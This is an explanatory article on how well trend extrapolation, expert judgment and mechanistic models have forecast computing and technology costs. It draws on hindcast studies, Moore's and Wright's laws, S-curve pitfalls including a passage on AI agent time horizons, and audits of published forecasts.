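# How well trend extrapolation has forecast computing, compared with expert judgment and models

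## Ways to forecast a computing trend and how to score them

Technology forecasting means predicting when a technology will arrive, how well it will perform or how fast it will spread. Computing forecasts are usually about a quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the operations a dollar buys or the electricity data centers use. The National Academies report *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* traces the modern discipline to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey of military technology that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The best-known forecast in computing is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later led the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years.

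Forecasters have three main ways of arriving at such a number. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past values and extending the curve. A judgmental forecast comes from the opinion of one or more people, whatever evidence they used. A mechanistic model starts from the causes of the quantity, such as physical limits, spending or the cost of an algorithm. Extrapolation needs almost no knowledge of the technology, which is why its record against the other two is worth examining. (The National Academies also list scenarios, but a scenario is a story about a possible future and seldom contains a number that anyone can score.)

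### One series, three forecasts

In an invented example, a dollar bought computing power of 1 million operations per second in 2010, and that amount doubled every two years to reach 32 million in 2020. Forecasters call this quantity price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum buys. In 2020, someone wants to forecast the figure for 2030.

The extrapolator finds the line or curve that best fits the historical points, then extends it (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*). The series doubled five times in ten years, so five more doublings give 1,024 million. Most of the risk of error comes from the choice of curve.

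For a judgmental forecast, someone asks ten chip engineers, who know of delays at the factories. Their median answer is 128 million. A more careful organizer might use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed to keep loud or senior people from swaying a panel. The experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. This method does not remove biases the whole panel shares. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three, which *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites as an example of the drawbacks of expert opinion.

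Someone building a mechanistic model splits price-performance into two factors, transistors per dollar and operations per second per transistor. Between 2010 and 2020, transistors per dollar rose 16-fold and operations per second per transistor doubled. The modeler believes that heat now prevents any further rise in operations per second per transistor, expects transistors per dollar to rise 16-fold again, and so forecasts 512 million operations per second per dollar. The expected 16-fold rise is itself a trend extrapolation, and most mechanistic models of technology include one.

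### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Computing trends need a logarithmic scale because they cover a wide range. On an ordinary chart 25 centimeters high with 1,024 at the top, the decade from 2010 to 2020 would lie in the bottom 8 millimeters. On a logarithmic chart, steady percentage growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and a ruler is enough to extend the line. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, as *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) points out, and a straight line is easier to read.

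The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then

doubling time in years = log 2 ÷ log(1 + g).

Growth of 41% a year means a doubling time of two years, and 59% a year means 18 months. The banker's shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works for slow growth, but for 41% it gives 1.7 years instead of two. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the natural logarithm of the transistor's cost fell by 0.50 a year, which is a 39% annual fall in price and a 65% annual rise in transistors per dollar. Both percentages describe the same rate of progress, with the price halving and transistors per dollar doubling every 1.4 years.

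Small errors in the growth rate compound. Over ten years, an 18-month doubling time gives 6.7 doublings, or about 100-fold growth, while a 24-month doubling time gives five, or 32-fold. Forecasts whose doubling times differ by six months therefore differ by a factor of about three after ten years and about ten after twenty (roughly 10,000-fold against 1,000-fold growth).

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the figure for 2030 turns out to be 256 million. The table adds a fourth entry, the no-change forecast that the quantity will keep its present value.

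| Forecast | Value (millions) | Plain error | Log error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | 1,024 | +768 | +2 |
| Mechanistic model | 512 | +256 | +1 |
| Judgmental forecast | 128 | −128 | −1 |
| No-change forecast | 32 | −224 | −3 |

The no-change forecast has a smaller plain error than both the extrapolation and the model, which is absurd for a quantity that grew eightfold. This happens because plain error penalizes forecasts that are too high far more than forecasts that are too low by the same factor. Log error, the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, treats a forecast of twice the outcome and a forecast of half the outcome as equally wrong. With base-2 logarithms, it measures the error in doublings.

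The no-change forecast is a minimum standard. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, recommend that anyone testing a new method compare it at least with such naive methods and with popular general-purpose ones, because authors can otherwise choose competing methods, data and error measures that make their own work look better. For a series that has doubled every two years, no-change is very easy to beat, and simple extrapolation is a harder test for an expert or a model. Simple methods have often been hard to beat elsewhere. In two of the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis organized, simple statistical methods did at least as well as complex ones, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. In a later competition with 100,000 series, the two best entries used machine learning that drew on many series at once, while machine learning applied to each series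 separately did poorly.

A single number also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. A prediction interval does, by giving a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. Suppose the extrapolator's 90% interval ran from 128 million to 8,192 million and the engineers' ran from 90 million to 180 million. The engineers had the better central forecast, but the outcome of 256 million fell outside their interval and inside the extrapolator's. One case is little evidence, however. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the outcome. Anyone can achieve this with intervals too wide to plan by, such as the extrapolator's, which spans a factor of 64, so good scoring rules penalize width as well as misses.

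Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, scored both kinds of forecast this way for six energy technologies. They took cost forecasts that experts had made in earlier years, generated others from curves of cost against time or cumulative production, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The curves' central forecasts were closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The curves' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost, as Way explained in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* In nearly every case, all the methods underestimated progress. The test covered at most ten years and no computing technology, but it compared experts and curves on the same question.

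The curve forecasts in that study were hindcasts. In a hindcast, the tester applies a method only to data up to a past date and scores its forecasts against what followed. This tests prediction, whereas a close fit to old data may show only that the curve was flexible. Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts on technology costs. For each possible year, they fitted the trend to the five most recent annual changes and forecast every later year in the record. They used a random walk with drift, in which each year's shock is permanent, so errors grow with the horizon. Clearly documented tests of this kind are uncommon. Of the 327 articles on extrapolating technology trends that Tsai and colleagues read in full, only 25 both described their methods and data clearly and measured the error on data held back from the fit.

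Experts cannot hindcast, or forecast past events as if the outcome were unknown, because they cannot forget what happened. Their judgment can be scored only on forecasts they wrote down at the time, often with a vague date or no stated probability. Any comparison therefore has only a few dozen forecasts from human judgment, against thousands from extrapolation, which can be run on past data.

### Bends and breaks

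No physical quantity grows exponentially forever, and many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. The commonest version is the logistic curve. Its growth rate at any moment is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − y/L), where y is the present level and L the ceiling. While y is small the bracket is nearly 1 and the curve is practically an exponential. Here is the invented series again, with no ceiling and with two different ones:

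| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2016 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 2030 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 2040 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

In 2020 the three curves lie within about 3% of one another, a difference that ordinary scatter in price data would hide. Twenty years later the highest is 34 times the lowest. Plotting y/(L − y) on a logarithmic scale turns a logistic curve into a straight line, but this requires the value of L, the curve's upper limit, which is unknown.

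Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data may not reveal where an S-curve will level off, even without noise. If a curve grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows, even unlimited perfect measurements from the early part contain no information about the ceiling. Forecasters who fit S-curves anyway tend to err by placing the bend close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. The paper uses forecasts of peak oil as an example. In 1956 M. King Hubbert predicted a world peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent one, but production has continued to rise. Knowledge from outside the series, such as a ceiling known on independent grounds, helps with this problem, which is an argument for mechanistic models.

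A current example is the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had fitted an exponential to it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found the bend at June 6, 2025. Based on Sandberg and colleagues' work, one would expect a bend just before the end of the data whether or not a real one exists. The few newest models, which have the longest horizons, also dominate the fit because Ge and colleagues minimized plain squared error, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone cannot rule out either curve. Nine months later, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues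 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that fast improvement had continued and that it was becoming harder to measure.

A structural break is a different kind of failure, a lasting change in the process behind a trend, after which the old curve no longer describes it. According to the National Academies, historical data lose much of their value for extrapolation if the forces driving a trend change substantially. Suppose that in 2020 the doubling time of the invented series lengthens from two years to four. By 2030 the figure is 181 million instead of 1,024 million. But in 2021 it is only 16% below the old line. One bad year could easily cause that gap, and a forecaster who declared a break at every such dip would mostly be wrong. Breaks can also speed a trend up. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their cost data, but judged them neither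 large nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

### Why the records are hard to compare

Extrapolation and expert judgment have seldom been used to forecast the same things. Forecasters can extrapolate transistors per chip because a long data series exists. People tend to ask experts about things with no such series, such as when a machine will first do some task. These questions are often harder, so comparing raw counts of hits and misses is unfair to the experts.

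The methods also overlap. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast, by someone who now works at METR, of the longest time horizon that AI agents would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. The historical trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecaster raised this to 24 because recent progress looked faster, and gave a range from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 (80th). In February a new model's time horizon was measured, very imprecisely, at about 12 hours, and the forecaster's guess for the end of the year rose to over 100. The January forecast was judgmental by definition, but most of the 24 hours came from the trend. Experts who did not use the past record might have done better if they had. *Long range subjective probability* describes Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, in which specialists forecasting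 changes of leader had trouble beating extrapolation from past frequencies, although reviewers of the study often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

The choice of trends can also bias the score. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so testing extrapolation only on well-known trends guarantees a good result. Careful studies face a milder form of this problem. Farmer and Lafond gathered all the cost series they could find, 66 in total, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. That suits their aim of studying technologies that improve, but a forecaster at the time would not have known which series to drop.

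Forecasts can also change what they describe. An epidemic forecast that frightens a government into action may look too pessimistic afterwards, but Sandberg and colleagues count such a forecast as a success. In computing, forecasts have often helped bring about what they predicted, since chipmakers wrote the expected pace of Moore's law into industry roadmaps and planned their work to meet it. When an extrapolation comes true partly for that reason, its success is weaker evidence that extrapolation will work where nobody is trying to meet the forecast.

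## Cost and performance curves tested on past data

Even a 30-year series contains only three separate decades, so a single technology gives few independent tests of a ten-year forecast. Researchers have therefore pooled dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer, and run the same forecasting test on past data for all of them. Most of these technologies are unrelated to computing, but pooling them shows how fast extrapolation errors usually grow.

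### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) made the first rigorous comparison in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected every series they could find that recorded a technology's cost and annual production in the same functional unit for at least ten consecutive years. They found 62 technologies in chemicals, hardware, energy and a few other fields, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They measured cost in inflation-adjusted dollars per unit, which is crude in places because, for example, a transistor on a modern chip is a different product from one sold individually decades ago.

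They tested six laws from earlier literature. In the table, y is unit cost, t is the year, q is that year's production and x is all production to date. The forecaster fits the constants a, b and c to the data.

| Law | What cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | log y = a·t + b |
| Wright | Cumulative production | log y = a·log x + b |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the year before | log y = a·log(x − q) + b |
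| Goddard | This year's production | log y = a·log q + b |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and earlier production | log y = a·log q + c·log(x − q) + b |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | log y = a·t + c·log x + b |

Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, each doubling of cumulative production lowers unit cost by a constant percentage. The usual explanation is learning by doing. Goddard credited economies of scale instead, so in his version cost depends on current rather than cumulative output. "Moore's law" here extends beyond Moore's own prediction about transistors to the hypothesis that any technology's cost falls exponentially with time, at a rate specific to that technology, regardless of how much anyone produces or spends on research.

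Nagy and colleagues ran a hindcast from every possible starting year, fitting each law by least squares to all the earlier data. Five of the laws together yielded 37,745 log errors. That number overstates the evidence, because forecasts of the year 2000 made in 1990 and 1991 miss most of the same surprises. The researchers' statistical model of the errors allowed for this overlap.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse than the others at short horizons. The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long ones, probably because its extra constant lets it fit noise. Nordhaus's law also has an extra constant. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The gaps among the other five laws were small. Errors grew faster with the horizon for Moore's law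 than for Wright's, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The choice of technology affected forecast errors about ten times as much as the choice of law. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast.

Wright's narrow win is also partly due to the hindcast's use of the production levels that the industry actually reached. Unlike Moore's law, which needs only the date, Wright's law needs cumulative production to predict cost. A forecaster in 1990 who wanted the cost in 2000 would first have had to forecast production, and any error there would have added to the law's own.

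To describe how errors grew, Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the square root of the log error:

√|log error| = α + β × (years ahead).

Depending on the law, α was between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028. The log error is the square of (α + β × years ahead), so it grows by more each year. The paper summarizes the slope as about 2.5% per year, but this doesn't mean that the error grows by 2.5% a year. With α = 0.17, β = 0.025 and base-10 logarithms (which the paper's chart of errors uses), a typical forecast is off by about 9% after one year, 50% after ten and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

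### Why time and production forecast almost equally well

Moore's and Wright's laws have very different economic meanings. If Wright is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law the purchases make no difference. It is odd, then, that the two forecast about equally well. Sahal had explained why in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g and cost falls exponentially at rate r:

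x = A·e^(gt) and y = B·e^(−rt).

The first equation gives t = log(x/A) ÷ g. Putting this into the second gives

y = B·(x/A)^(−r/g),

which is Wright's law with an exponent of r/g. Solar panels make a convenient example. Their cost has fallen by about 10% a year, and production was doubling roughly every three years, so g is 0.23 and the exponent is 0.43. Each doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by 26%. One forecaster counts years and the other counts panels, and they arrive at the same price.

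Nagy and colleagues checked this on their data. In almost every series, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured Wright exponents were close to r/g. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' errors were in the same direction and of similar size in the vast majority of cases.

The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If solar production began to double every two years instead of three, and cumulative production grew at the new rate, Wright's law would predict costs falling at 15% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. After ten years, the cost would be 22% of its starting level by Wright's law and 37% by Moore's. The database has too few such cases to tell which forecast would be better. Nagy and colleagues suspect that Moore's law would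 do significantly worse over longer periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long spans. But over a decade or so, forecasters who lack production figures lose little accuracy by using time alone.

### The error of a random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues found their error formula by trying many shapes and keeping the one that fitted. Farmer and Lafond derived theirs from the random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant drift μ plus a random shock of variance s². The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes, which depends only on the first and last costs in that period because the values between them cancel. The forecast of log cost h years ahead is today's log cost plus h times the estimated drift.

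This forecast has two sources of error. Over the next h years, h new permanent shocks add a variance of hs². The estimated drift is also wrong, because the last m shocks pushed the average up or down. An average of m shocks has variance s²/m. The forecaster multiplies the mistake by h, so its variance becomes h²s²/m. If past and future shocks are independent, the two variances add up:

variance of the log error = s²(h + h²/m).

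For a ten-year forecast from ten years of changes, h + h²/m is 10 + 100/10 = 20, so the variance is 20s² and the standard deviation is about 4.5s. Half of the variance comes from future shocks and half from error in estimating the drift. Unlimited past data would remove only the second half, leaving a standard deviation of 3.2s. With five years of data instead of ten, the standard deviation would be 5.5s. When the horizon is longer than the record, most of the variance comes from the drift estimate, since that term grows with the square of h.

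Nagy and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression line through the logarithms, a method that treats each year's shock as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

Real costs also have runs of good and bad years. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond built a version with correlated shocks, in which the yearly change is μ + v + θ·(last year's v), where v is a fresh random shock. If θ is positive, part of this year's luck repeats next year. The forecast stays the same but its error grows:

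variance = s² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(h + h²/m) − 2θ].

With h = 10 and m = 10, raising θ from 0 to 0.63 increases the variance from 20s² to 35s² and the standard deviation from 4.5s to 5.9s.

In their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. With independent shocks, the formula roughly predicted how errors grew with the horizon, but the actual squared errors were twice as large as predicted. With θ = 0.63, it matched the errors well at nearly every horizon, though it slightly underestimated them at one and two years. The distribution of errors also had roughly the predicted shape. Beyond 11 years, costs seem to have fallen a little more slowly than forecast, but few series are long enough to test this.

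The match is less impressive than it looks because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit these same errors. When they estimated θ separately for each series and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which their test rejected. The higher value may therefore reflect something else, such as real changes in drift. Still, a single value had to fit the errors at all twenty horizons, and it could easily have failed to do so.

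When they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as the formula predicts for a constant drift. If trends often changed permanently, longer records would have helped less because the older data would have been misleading. This is some of the best evidence that structural breaks in technology costs are uncommon, at least over a decade or two.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The table gives ten-year forecasts for four technologies, each based on ten years of data and calculated from Farmer and Lafond's figures. The last two columns show the factor by which the outcome could exceed or fall short of the forecast and still lie inside a 95% band.

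| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly shock s | Forecast fall in cost over ten years | Band, independent shocks | Band, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold | 8.2 | 16 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | 28 | 84 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 330-fold | 17 | 42 |

These bands are slightly too narrow, because they treat s as known when the forecaster must estimate it from the same ten years. They are still wide enough that, with correlated shocks, a forecast that transistor costs will fall 148-fold is compatible with a fall of anywhere from 9-fold to about 2,400-fold. A no-change forecast would be badly wrong for almost any outcome in that range, which is partly why extrapolating transistor costs has such a good reputation. For DRAM, the pessimistic end of the band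 is practically no improvement.

### Smooth curves against steps

Both of those studies looked at cost. Performance can move quite differently, because it stays at the level of the best product on the market until a better one is released. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracked the best commercial product for 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. It proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat for a while, then jumps.

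The model estimates the size of the next jump and the wait before it. For each estimate, it combines the technology's own history with that of the other technologies, so it can forecast even a technology with little or no record. In a second version, Sood and colleagues added explanatory variables, including the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies.

They held back the last five years of each series, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them from the rest. They moved every smooth curve so that it started from the last known value, which made the comparison fairer. These are the median errors, in logarithms, for versions without explanatory variables:

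| Model | Median error |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No change | 0.24 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

The exponential did much worse than the no-change forecast, the opposite of what one would expect from the cost studies. The explanatory variables reduced the error to 0.13 for Step And Wait and to 0.30 for the exponential.

Much of the disagreement with the cost studies comes from the choice of technologies and horizon. Incandescent lamps went almost 20 years between steps on average, so the best five-year forecast for them was often no change. A median over 25 technologies gives such cases as much weight as computer memory. But in the versions with explanatory variables, the exponential had a smaller error than Step And Wait for three of the five memory technologies (semiconductor, magneto-optical and holographic storage) and a larger error for magnetic and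 optical disks.

The test also covered only one five-year period per technology, so it has at most 25 outcomes, all from the same years. Over five years, a curve with the right growth rate can still lose the comparison because the next product launch comes a year late. Timing errors matter less over twenty years, when many steps add up to something close to a smooth curve. Sood and colleagues conclude that Moore's law does not generalize across markets, but they mean a law with a fixed doubling time. Nagy and colleagues let each technology have its own rate, so the two studies do not conflict on that point.

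### Experts against curves

No study has tested expert forecasts of computing costs against fitted curves with comparable care. The closest is a test by Meng and colleagues, in which curves generally forecast the costs of six energy technologies better than experts did. That test did not include computing. In Farmer and Lafond's data, energy technologies improved by 10% a year or less and computer hardware by 30% or more, so experts in the two fields face rather different problems.

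Even within energy, the six technologies count as fewer than six independent trials. Meng and colleagues attribute the general underestimate of progress to policies and to social and market forces that changed the whole sector. These would have pushed several of the costs in the same direction, causing errors in both the experts' forecasts and the curves'. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. They did call for work on expert overconfidence. The experts' forecasts for 2030 again had mostly narrower ranges than the curves', which would be justified only if the experts knew considerably more.

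Experts may do better when asked to rate a technology's design instead of forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much customization it needs, which they can judge fairly reliably. The researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83 to 100%. The method is most useful for new technologies, which have no past cost curve to extend.

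### Disk drives in 2020

Kryder's law, one of the most famous trends in computing after Moore's law, describes the rapid growth of hard disks' areal density, the number of bits per square inch. It is named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. In the version that Sood and colleagues quote, density rises 1,000-fold every 10.5 years, or doubles about every 13 months. Over a much longer record, they found a doubling time of 28 months for magnetic storage.

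In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) used a more cautious rate, assuming that density would keep growing by about 40% a year. They were estimating how good hard disks would be in 2020 to judge which new kinds of memory might replace them by then. At that rate, a 2.5-inch drive with two platters (the spinning disks that hold the data) would store about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. Density would grow about 40-fold over the eleven years, so the forecast implied a starting point of about 1 terabyte.

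In 2020, a two-platter drive of that size held 2 terabytes, one-twentieth of the forecast. Even the largest 3.5-inch drive in January 2025, with about ten platters, held only 36 terabytes. The forecast price was $1 a terabyte, but small drives sold for very roughly $20 to $40 a terabyte.

Farmer and Lafond's formula shows whether chance alone could explain such a miss. Their 20 years of disk prices give 19 yearly changes, with s = 0.32. For an eleven-year forecast, h + h²/m is 11 + 121/19 = 17.4, and the standard deviation is 0.32 × √17.4 = 1.33. The 95% band is a factor of 14 in either direction, so both misses lie outside it. Allowing for correlated shocks raises the standard deviation to 1.79 and widens the band to a factor of 33, which puts the capacity miss inside the band and the price miss near its edge.

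This test favors extrapolation because it places the band around Kryder and Kim's forecast instead of around the trend. The natural logarithm of disk prices had been falling by 0.58 a year. Extending that trend for eleven years would have given a forecast of a 590-fold fall, or an 18-fold fall at the pessimistic end of the wider band. The price of a terabyte of ordinary 3.5-inch disk actually fell about fivefold, from very roughly $100 in 2009 to $20 in 2020. That is well outside the band and looks like a structural break. Kryder and Kim's lower growth rate was a correction in the right direction, but it was far too small.

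The break was hard to identify while it was happening. In November 2014, The Register (2014) reported that 2.5-inch drives mostly held 500 gigabytes per platter, and the best held 667. The 2009 forecast implied about 2.7 terabytes per platter by then, four to five times more. But the wider 95% band for a five-year forecast is a factor of eight, so a forecaster relying on the formula alone could still have attributed the shortfall to chance. The Register also knew that packing more bits onto a platter was becoming harder and much more expensive, and that reaching the forecast would have required density to rise 44-fold in six years. It correctly predicted that this would not happen.

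## Audits of published technology forecasts

Experts cannot hindcast, but many published forecasts decades ago that anyone can now check against what happened. Several researchers have collected and scored such forecasts, sometimes hundreds at a time. These audits cover forecasts made by many methods, including expert judgment. Many of the forecasts are vague, so the results depend heavily on how the auditors interpreted them and what they counted as correct.

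### Scoring a vague forecast

Analysts at the Tauri Group, a US consultancy, and its successor BryceTech carried out the largest audits. The first, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), covered 310 verifiable forecasts, according to New Space Economy. An extension in 2012 verified 1,055. The group's later audit, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), covered only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins extracted 769 from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and the team could verify 435. Of these, 128 were about technology and the rest about population, the economy and other subjects.

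The team wrote a lexicon that gave each common vague expression a fixed meaning, and it dropped forecasts with words like "perhaps". Even so, 41% of the verified forecasts needed moderate or heavy interpretation. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This could have come true in quite different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Another forecast in the same document was that soldiers would be using a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka already fit that description in 1942, so the analysts assumed that they had misunderstood the forecast.

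Fye et al. and Mullins both counted a forecast as right if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the 2018 audit, criticizes this rule for treating every forecast as a prediction of a date, which many were not. For example, a 1978 document predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was only 6% too low, but the audit scored it as wrong because employment had reached 55% in 1985.

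The scoring rule allows much larger errors for fast trends. Three years of leeway allows an error of 3% for a quantity that grows by 1% a year, but a factor of 2.8 for one that doubles every two years. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Their data did not show why, but the scoring rule may be part of the reason.

### Whether and when

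Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of each forecast, including the maturity of the technology and the type of publication. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but expert sourcing produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

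Experts can be better than curve-fitters at predicting which events will happen and still score worse, because a forecast counts as correct only if the event happens close to the predicted date. Suppose each group makes 100 ten-year forecasts. Eighty of the experts' events eventually occur, but only 25 within three years of the predicted date, so the experts score 25%. Sixty of the curve-fitters' events occur, 40 of them on time, so the curve-fitters score 40%. This pattern is plausible for technology. An engineer may know what laboratories are building and which problems look solvable, but the date also depends on budgets and other people's decisions. Fitting a curve gives a date directly, but that date is useless if the trend stops.

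The 2018 audit did not find this pattern. The table gives its results for the five methods with reasonable sample sizes, excluding 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years.

| Method | Forecasts | Events that occurred | Occurred on time | Success rate | Average date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 | 38 | 49% | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | 15 | 42% | 7.3 |
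| Models | 107 | 63 | 41 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 64 | 40 | 31% | 6.7 |
| Expert sourcing | 58 | 19 | 10 | 17% | 10.1 |

Only a third of the events forecast by experts had happened at all, compared with two-thirds of those forecast from quantitative trends. Among events that did happen, the trend forecasts were also more often on time. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 document, a RAND report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, so the bottom row mostly reflects the accuracy of that one report.

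Models did about as well as quantitative trends. The difference in their success rates could easily be chance (p = 0.10), and the models' date errors were slightly smaller. Quantitative trends beat scenarios and expert sourcing by more than chance would explain.

Mullins also tested whether each method did worse than random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. That test can't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing. Expert sourcing scored below 21%, but there was too little evidence to conclude that it was worse than guessing.

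### Long horizons

The audits differ on whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% beyond that. Mullins found about 34% at ten years, the same at 11 to 20 years, and 37% beyond 20. Mullins's rate held steady partly because the timing error allowed for a correct forecast grows with the horizon, to nine years either way for a 30-year forecast. Both audits used this rule, so it can't explain why their results differ. The choice of documents may matter more. Open Philanthropy picked serious studies for Mullins's 2018 audit, preferring those whose authors had put substantial work into their forecasts.

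A third audit found much higher accuracy for even longer-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. They excluded statements too vague to assess, reworded others, and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 to 1. A forecast counted as entirely true if a working system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use. The average score was 0.76.

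This score is not comparable with the 14%. Kott and Perconti's rule gives full marks to a 1996 forecast of a weapon for 2020 even if the weapon appeared in 2003, whereas the 30% rule would require it to appear between 2013 and 2027. Some forecasts were also easy. One, from 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force already had such a missile in service in the early 1990s. A no-change forecast would have done well on items like that, but Kott and Perconti did not score one.

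### Did visible trends make computing predictable?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright had a panel judge the forecasts for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication to be right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field.

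*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) explains that the panel's eight members rated each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized") to 5, and that Albright counted a forecast as right if its average was 2 or lower. A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". A forecast with seven 2s and one 3 therefore failed, and a forecast with any 3s could pass only if at least one judge gave it a 1. This rule may have favored computing forecasts, since judges may have been readier to call them remarkable during the internet boom.

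About 45% of the 100 forecasts passed. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them. After considering other readings of that remark, Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

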